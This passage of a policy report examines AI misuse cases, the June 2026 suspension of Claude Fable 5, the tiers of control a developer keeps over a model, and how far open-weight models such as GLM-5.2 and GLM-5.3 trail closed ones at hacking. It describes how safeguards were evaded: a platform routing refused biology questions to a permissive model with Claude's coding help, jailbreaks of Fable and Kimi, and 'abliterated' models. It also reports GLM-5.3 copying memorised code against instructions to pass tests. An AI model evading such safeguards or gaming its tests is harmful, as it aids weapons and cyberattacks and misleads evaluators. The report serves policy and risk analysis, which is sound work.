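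Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. They may also have chosen Claude because it was better than their alternatives. Later cases support this second explanation, because Anthropic has described several state-linked users who went to great trouble to hide their use of Claude, which would make no sense if they wanted publicity.

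The attribution to China and the 80 to 90 per cent figure still rest largely on records that Anthropic holds. The critics gave little reason to doubt that outsiders supplied the scaffold for Anthropic's model.

### The disclosures of 2026

Others had misused Claude Code before GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, describes a large extortion operation that used it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals and lone activists working in much the same way as GTG-1002. They no longer had to build an attack framework, which Klein called the hardest part, because anyone can download a ready-made one.

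Some of these attackers were also harder to identify because they used other people's accounts. One activist used only stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. Extortionists whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters collective used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The same report presented five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not name the scientists' countries or institutions, and did not claim that any of them intended harm. The cases were hard to judge because the research could also lead to vaccines or medicines.

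The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had already arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the developer returned within days. He then added a test that failed if a forbidden biology question reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

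In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu in mammals. Classifiers on stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. A third user reached the much stronger Opus 5 through a reseller and, in about an hour, got a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

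The last two cases concerned toxins. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so they mostly allowed this work. Anthropic closed the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that filters cannot reliably separate good from bad purposes in such research, and that only users it has verified should have access to the strongest biological abilities. It did not regard the five cases as evidence of an imminent attack. It also searched thirty days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

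### When detection comes too late

Catching misuse afterwards is more useful when there is a longer gap between the model's help and the harm. In computer crime that gap may be very short. One of the ShinyHunters attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that notices the next morning can warn the company and prevent further theft, but the attacker will still have the data already stolen.

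Distillation presents the same problem. Anthropic says Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train its Qwen models. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second group. Answers collected before a ban can still be used for training, and the resulting model does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

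Biological research gives a provider more time, although the possible harm is far worse. A grant application comes long before a finished virus, and Anthropic thought the bird flu project was in its very early phases. A warning at that stage could still lead a government to intervene. Closing an account would be useless after a contagious pathogen had been released. The provider therefore needs to detect the misuse while people still have laboratory work to do, and it may have only one chance if the user needs only one good answer.

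Blocking requests in advance avoids the delay, but it also stops legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked part of it. The company turned to open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

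### How misuse of open-weight models comes to light

When someone runs a model privately, no provider receives the requests, so other people can discover misuse only from its effects or from something the user reveals. Journalists could count the image models of real people on Hugging Face because users had posted them publicly. Hugging Face could delete those files, but it could not see the pictures that people made with them at home.

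A user of an open-weight model may also be discovered because he uses a closed one. In its 2026 report, Anthropic described a China-based developer of software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, whose test scenario included twelve targets in Taiwan. He had connected the software to a model on his own internal network, and Anthropic learned of this only because he was also using Claude. Anthropic banned his Claude accounts, but the ban could not shut off the other model. Anthropic did not name that model, so it may not have been open-weight.

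An investigator can examine what an attacker did to the victim's computers, but the commands may not show which model wrote them, or whether a model wrote them at all. Anthropic had a record of requests for GTG-1002, but there is no comparable record for the cyberattacks linked to DeepSeek's models or the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's.

Researchers' tests are easier to document, but they show only what a model could do for a malicious user. In September 2026 the security firm Mindgard spent a week bypassing the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Closed models can be vulnerable too, since the GTG-1002 hackers also got past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic eventually noticed them, but Moonshot would have no way to notice someone doing the same on a private machine. CBS News also found more than 8,000 models on Hugging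 Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals somebody has removed. This is good evidence that such models are easy to get, though it doesn't show how many people use them to do harm.

### Why the published cases lean towards closed models

A count of published cases would make closed models look much more dangerous, relative to open-weight models, than they are. Suppose people misuse both kinds equally often, but one case in five becomes public for closed models and one in a hundred for open-weight models. Published cases involving closed models would then outnumber those involving open-weight models by twenty to one. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

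A large collection of cases has the same problem if it comes from one provider. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that skill at coordinating AI systems now separates the most dangerous users from the rest better than technical skill does. That may be true of the people it caught, but the sample excludes anyone who used only an open-weight model or misused Claude without being noticed. Anthropic also chooses which cases to describe in detail, and in its 2026 report it presents them as the most notable and novel, not as typical.

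Some of the imbalance is probably real. The scientists and weapons developers in the 2026 report used false identities, resellers and foreign servers to reach Claude when they could have simply downloaded an open-weight model, presumably because they thought Claude was worth the trouble. But people who were satisfied with an open-weight model had no reason to appear in Anthropic's records, and the chikungunya platform shows how better safeguards can increase their number. After its developer sent the forbidden questions elsewhere, Anthropic's filters had fewer dangerous requests to block, and Anthropic knew less about what the scientists were asking.

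## The suspension of Claude Fable 5, and what each form of access lets a developer take back

Users whom Anthropic bans for misuse can come back through new accounts, as the developer of the chikungunya platform did. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order that it could obey only by switching off Claude Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier, for everybody. Anthropic took the model offline within hours and brought it back about 18 days later. Four days into the suspension, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model, which nobody could have taken offline in the same way.

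### Who ordered the suspension, and why

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, who use it for defensive cybersecurity.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued the order in a letter on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company cut off everyone because it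 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That evening Willison ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute through the API. The model last answered just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59, about four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, he got an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which sells access to Claude, also revoked access to Fable "for all users in all regions" at Anthropic's request, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

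Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A report by Amazon researchers had triggered the order. The researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

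Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked, but argued that it gave nobody anything new. It tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration and reported that all eight could, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government has offered less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department handled assessments.

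The order's legal basis was also doubtful. It treated remote use of a model as an export, but the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). US export rules generally exempt technology that anyone can already obtain, so a developer that publishes its weights may escape the kind of order Anthropic received.

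### The terms of the return

Mythos came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government could approve Mythos's users by name, unlike Fable's, because there were few of them and Anthropic knew which organisations they were.

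The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also promised to give government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded an agreement to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

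Anthropic could not retract the answers Fable had given in its first three days by suspending it. But it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, which gave it a chance to find people who had used the technique before the shutdown.

Switching off a model can also harm the people who depend on it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reported that the episode had made customers see a need for fallback options, and that many more American companies were talking about open models. A company that runs its own copy of a model is safe from a sudden suspension. If enough customers switch to open models for that reason, suspending models will reduce the number of users a developer can cut off.

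### Two models that nobody can recall

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of its day, to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter. It released the weights under the MIT licence on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). For those three days, Z.ai could have withdrawn the model almost as completely as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

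The GLM-5.2 weights take up 1.51 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in about three hours and twenty minutes. Anthropic needed longer than that to switch off Fable. Nvidia also lists a version of the weights in its own catalogue (NVIDIA, *GLM-5.2*). If Z.ai had wanted to withdraw the weights, it could have deleted its page and asked Nvidia to remove its version, but it would have had no list of the other people who held copies.

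An update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI had finished for free users by 29 April and expected to finish for paying users later that day. Users did not have to install anything or know about the problem.

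Suppose the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published after testing what a hostile user could do with them. OpenAI could have released a repaired version, and most people would presumably have wanted it once they heard about the fault, but anyone who preferred the faulty version could have kept it. A developer can therefore still correct many accidental faults in an open-weight model, though more slowly. It has much less chance of removing a dangerous ability, because the people who would misuse it are the least likely to install the new version.

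### The tiers of access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed an option between keeping a model secret and publishing it, in which the developer lets people use the model without giving them a copy. The developer would have to limit what people could do with the model and prevent them from escaping those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to do both. An API still prevents most alteration, but it limits use less well than it did in 2022, when people mostly read a model's output, because a scaffold can now execute that output as commands.

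Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of release, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open release gives the developer less control over risks but makes it easier for outsiders to examine the system. The table divides access more finely than Solaiman does, because "API access" now covers arrangements in which different parties control the tools.

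| Tier | Can the developer choose the tools? | See the use? | Identify the user? | Correct the model? | End access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Partly, by agreement | Mostly | The organisation, and staff if it names them | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's own app | Mostly | Yes | The account holder, if honest | Yes | Yes |
| API with hosted tools | Only the hosted ones | Requests and hosted tools | The paying customer | Yes | Yes |
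| Plain API | No | Requests and answers only | The paying customer | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by API | No | Training examples, requests and answers | The paying customer | Yes, but private versions need retraining | Yes |
| Weights on a customer's servers | Only by contract | Only what the customer reports | The customer, not its users | If the customer installs the update | By contract or lawsuit |
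| Open weights | No | No | No | Only for willing users | No |

A developer loses these powers in stages. It gives up the choice of tools as soon as it sells a plain API, but it can still end access until the weights leave its servers. A plan that relies on developers to limit the power given to AI systems therefore runs into difficulty even with an ordinary closed model.

### One unattended agent at every tier

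Suppose somebody leaves an agent running unattended for a week with access to a command line. On the third day, the developer has reason to believe the agent is doing harm.

If one of the developer's own employees started the agent, the developer controls the computer as well as the model. It can disconnect the machine and retrain the model before anyone runs the agent again. It also has a log of every command, but someone has to read it. OpenAI's control of its own agents did not prevent them from breaking into Hugging Face.

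A vetted partner, such as a power company that uses Mythos to look for flaws in its network, would probably run the agent on its own computers. The developer could have made human supervision a condition of access, but it would depend on the partner to comply. On the third day, the developer can stop answering the agent's requests. It can also call the partner, whose staff can disconnect the computer and check for damage.

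When an app executes commands on the developer's servers, the developer can limit the length of a session, which might prevent the week-long run from starting. If it does start, the developer can delete the virtual machine and any programs the agent left running on it. Claude Code fits this tier less neatly because its commands usually run on the user's own computer.

With hosted tools on an API, the customer writes the scaffold, but commands run on the developer's servers. The developer sees each command and its result and can shut down the machine that runs them. It can't stop the customer from also connecting a command line on a laptop, where a command could do harm that the developer would see only as text.

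Most OpenClaw users reach a closed model through the plain API. When the developer closes the account, the agent stops at its next request, but any program it has already started keeps running, as Ash's two background programs would have done. The scaffold also keeps its permissions and may already be set up to use another model. The software company Notion disabled Fable after Lutnick's order and moved its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). That was a sensible way to keep customers' work going, but a user banned for misuse can switch models in the same way.

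Fine-tuning by API lets a customer alter the model without receiving it. The customer sends examples, and the developer uses them to train a private version on its own servers. In this case the customer might have trained the agent never to pause and ask for approval. Casper and colleagues note that several research groups have shown that such interfaces can be used to tamper with a model's safeguards. The developer therefore needs to inspect the examples and test the result. It can shut down the private version on the third day as easily as any other version. A repair takes longer, because an improvement to the original model does not reach the private version until someone retrains that version.

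Once the weights are on a customer's own servers, the developer receives no requests from the agent and may never learn about it. If a victim complains, the developer can demand under its contract that the customer stop the agent, but a lawsuit would take much longer than the week the agent runs. Encryption could restore some control if the weights ran only on chips that had to fetch a new key from the developer each day. A large cloud company that hosts a model is easier to deal with than an ordinary customer, because it has staff on duty and a business relationship to protect. AWS, for example, cut off Fable when Anthropic asked.

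When an agent runs on open weights, the developer has no record of it and no account to close. The user, a company that rents him the hardware, or the police can stop it if they can reach the machine. A victim can also block the agent's connection or change the passwords it is using. These remedies don't require the developer's help, and they work equally well against an agent that runs on a closed model.

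### Recall and shutdown in law

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems (finished products) but not separately for the models inside them. Withdrawal is meant to keep a product from reaching more customers, and recall to get it back from those who have it or to disable it.

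Anthropic's suspension of Fable was both a withdrawal and a recall. Z.ai could withdraw GLM-5.2 only in part, and could not recall the downloaded copies. But the definition of recall covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the result, so a provider that asked every host it knew of to delete a model could argue that it had complied, even while private copies kept running.

One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, asks companies to tell the authorities early about models that may pose systemic risks. It calls this especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. The Commission therefore has its best opportunity to act on open weights before they are released.

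California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied even earlier. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and exceeded a set amount of computing, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers feared that this would make them responsible for other people's copies. The final text limited the shutdown to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". This made compliance possible, but a company that had published its weights could have complied by switching off only its own servers. California's later law on the largest models, SB 53 of 2025, has no shutdown requirement.

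SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, whoever had developed those models. This could have stopped some uses of open weights that the developer could not shut down itself. But the requirement would have applied only to customers who rented enough computing power to train one of the largest models, and running one agent for a week takes a tiny fraction of that.

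## GLM-5.2: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, better closed models already existed. The lag between them is a measure of how long society has to prepare. British and American government testers both found GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best closed models at short hacking tasks. Other tests of GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, suggest a lag of six months or more.

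### How to measure a lag

An open-weight model's lag can be measured as the number of months between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is convenient for this because it combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, publishes the index.

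Kimi K2.6, for example, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60 in a table published by Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, at 150.00, in August 2025. The first closed model in the table to pass 151.60 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

The gap can also be measured in points on a given day, and this figure jumps whenever either side releases a better model. On 20 April, Kimi K2.6 was 6.13 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the highest-scoring closed model in the table at 157.73. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35, and the gap grew to 7.75 points, although Kimi K2.6 still matched the closed models of five months before its own release. By 1 September the gap in points was down to five, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source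 AI* (2026).

Small errors in the scores can change a lag by months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 instead, and its lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is about 148 to 159 points. The average lag of several models is therefore more reliable than the lag of one.

A measured lag also shows only how long ago closed models were as good as today's open-weight ones, not when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. The calculation leaves out closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet, and some of those may take much longer to match.

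### Government tests of GLM-5.2

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and finding flaws in software. The 18 easiest needed only a general technical background, while the eight hardest were meant for people with more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from February 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* This result put GLM-5.2 four months behind closed models.

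The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks without human help. The main one, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated an overall lag of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

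AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill for one step or been unable to carry out a long plan. AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

How far DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed closed models depended on the type of task. On the short tasks it matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older. On the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking even when it was released. But a full-length run on the range cost only about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either version of Opus. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro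 sometimes succeeded by chance, but not if it always failed at the same step.

A lag of a few months can still leave a large difference in ability. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that in July 2026 the best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps of the same range, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen came that April, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its findings on GLM-5.2 did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

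CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Over a wider range of subjects, it was level only with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag about six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
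| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
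| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The science and mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the models. PortBench separates them much better, and because CAISI has never published it, developers can't have trained their models on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

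CAISI took some care to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the set-up worked. For the capability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their external filters, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to compare what models can do, but the public can't get those versions.

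### When the better model refuses

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI tried, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and biology that could serve good or bad ends, and it attempted all of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

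Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, and the test therefore gives little direct support to the claim that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind Opus 4.7 at hacking. There may also be no lag for an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, because a weaker open-weight model may help him more. But attackers do sometimes get past the safeguards, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals on many subjects, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

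### The general lag and the hacking lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven points, on its general index. In May, Edwards and Emberson (2026) updated this estimate for Epoch in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They found that the gap had averaged four months and eight points since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tech Jacks Solutions reports a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap, so the increase from seven to eight may be due to chance.

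Other methods give similar or slightly longer lags. Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Lyptus Research used the same measure on 291 hacking tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months, The Decoder reported. Lyptus also found that the length of task models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could manage hacking tasks about half as long as closed ones could. On a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

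Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, according to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model on Hugging Face. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

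On 16 October Epoch AI published a measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking alone. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's Cyber ECI, but closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. Epoch built this index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct a working attack.

The estimated hacking lag rose from four months in June to six or seven in August, but the difference must come largely from the tests used. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February 2026, around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 had already matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks and CAISI's tests, and Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on benchmarks for building attacks.

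Anthropic's own tests suggest a shorter lag for GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview dates from April, so GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up in about four months. The difference of six attempts could easily be chance. On a second, internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic sells closed models and used these results to warn about an open-weight rival, so independent replication would be useful, and it is possible for ExploitBench because that test is public.

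### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks can make the lag disappear. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software. That was better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where the model must turn a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.3 came behind both, Axios reported. An index made up mostly of attack-building tests will therefore tend to show a longer lag than one that gives more weight to finding flaws. Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind at hacking than at other work, but CAISI's suggest the opposite.

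Training aimed at particular tests can also make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. Developers may train on problems that resemble a public benchmark, or fail to remove its questions from their training data. They have much less opportunity to do either with private benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. The poor PortBench result fits this pattern.

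Two problems may exaggerate the lag on private tests, and so the difference between public and private results. Some testers keep their questions from Chinese developers by using other hosting companies, whose versions of the models sometimes work less well. Some closed-model developers have also had access to supposedly private questions. But real work may resemble benchmarks even less than the private tests do, in which case the practical lag could be longer.

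The Israeli security firm Irregular found signs of memorisation when it tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. Code memorised from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original program can identify what the testers changed. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory even though the instructions forbade it. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so memorisation may raise the scores of both open and closed models without changing the gap between them much.

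GLM-5.3 could do more than recall information, however. Irregular also gave it 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that some AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release. They valued its speed and simplicity, which doesn't show that it was as capable as the best closed models.

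Results also depend on the scaffold, the prompt and the amount of text a model may produce. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the hacking tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. A tester who gives closed models a larger budget or a better scaffold will therefore find a longer lag. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. Its ExploitBench score was 21.4 per cent in CAISI's report but 24 per cent in the joint assessment about two weeks later.

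The same benchmark can produce very different scores depending on how it is graded. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent when CAISI gave credit for each stage of an attack, such as crashing the program or reading its memory, and 14 per cent when Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Partial credit shows progress sooner, but a model that reliably gets through the early stages may still be unable to finish an attack.

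The lag is also uncertain because it depends on which dates are compared. Closed-model developers may have better models that they haven't released, so open models probably trail the best existing model by longer than they trail the best released one. For most attackers, the release date matters because they can't use an unreleased model. But a developer that spends months testing a model internally can learn what it makes possible and warn people who may need to prepare. An open model's release can be dated from its announcement or from the day its weights were published, which were about two weeks apart for GLM-5.3.

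A reasonable estimate of the lag in hacking is four to seven months, since AISI, CAISI, Lyptus and Epoch all got figures in that range using different tests. The evidence for other kinds of work is less consistent, and estimates based only on public benchmarks probably understate the lag. These figures don't show whether the lag will last, though Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced a month after GLM-5.2, provides some evidence.

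### Firefox fixes that had not reached users

Open-source developers often publish a security fix in their public code before users receive the update. An attacker can read the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Few people used to have the expertise to do this. On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had done it for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

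Epoch's researchers gave the model a version of Firefox and the later changes to its public code. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the model then worked alone to identify the security fixes, choose flaws it could use and combine them into an attack. The attack could read any file on a victim's computer once they visited a web page. The attack worked on every Firefox release between 17 September and 26 October, and each version took the model 12 to 48 hours.

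This test was harder than the one in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an earlier study of 18 Firefox fixes. That study used only the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. Here, GLM-5.3 also had to escape the browser's sandbox to read a victim's files.

For each release, GLM-5.3 made that escape by finding and using a flaw that nobody had yet made public, not through the published fixes. The same flaw worked every time, so the six attacks are not six independent successes. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch's warning. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in a similar way and failed, though a better model might succeed.

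If Epoch's lag of six to seven months holds for this kind of attack, closed models could already have carried it out early in 2026. Software makers would then have had about half a year to use those models to find the sandbox flaw, or to shorten the delay between publishing fixes and delivering them. The flaw was still there in October. Epoch did not show that an early-2026 model could have carried out the whole attack, so Mozilla may have had less time. Still, the result shows that a lag protects people only if somebody uses the time to make repairs.

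### When a frontier model fits on a home computer

GLM-5.2 is too large for a home computer. Its base model has about 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and GLM-5.3 is no smaller. A second lag therefore separates the release of a closed model from the time when an equally good model can run on equipment that people own.

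In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated this lag at a year or less for models that fit on consumer graphics cards. If the lag were the same for hacking, a home computer would be able to run a model that hacks as well as Opus 4.6 by February 2027. But Epoch's estimate was for general performance, and nobody appears to have published a similar one for hacking. Small models may do well on short questions and still fail at attacks that take many hours.

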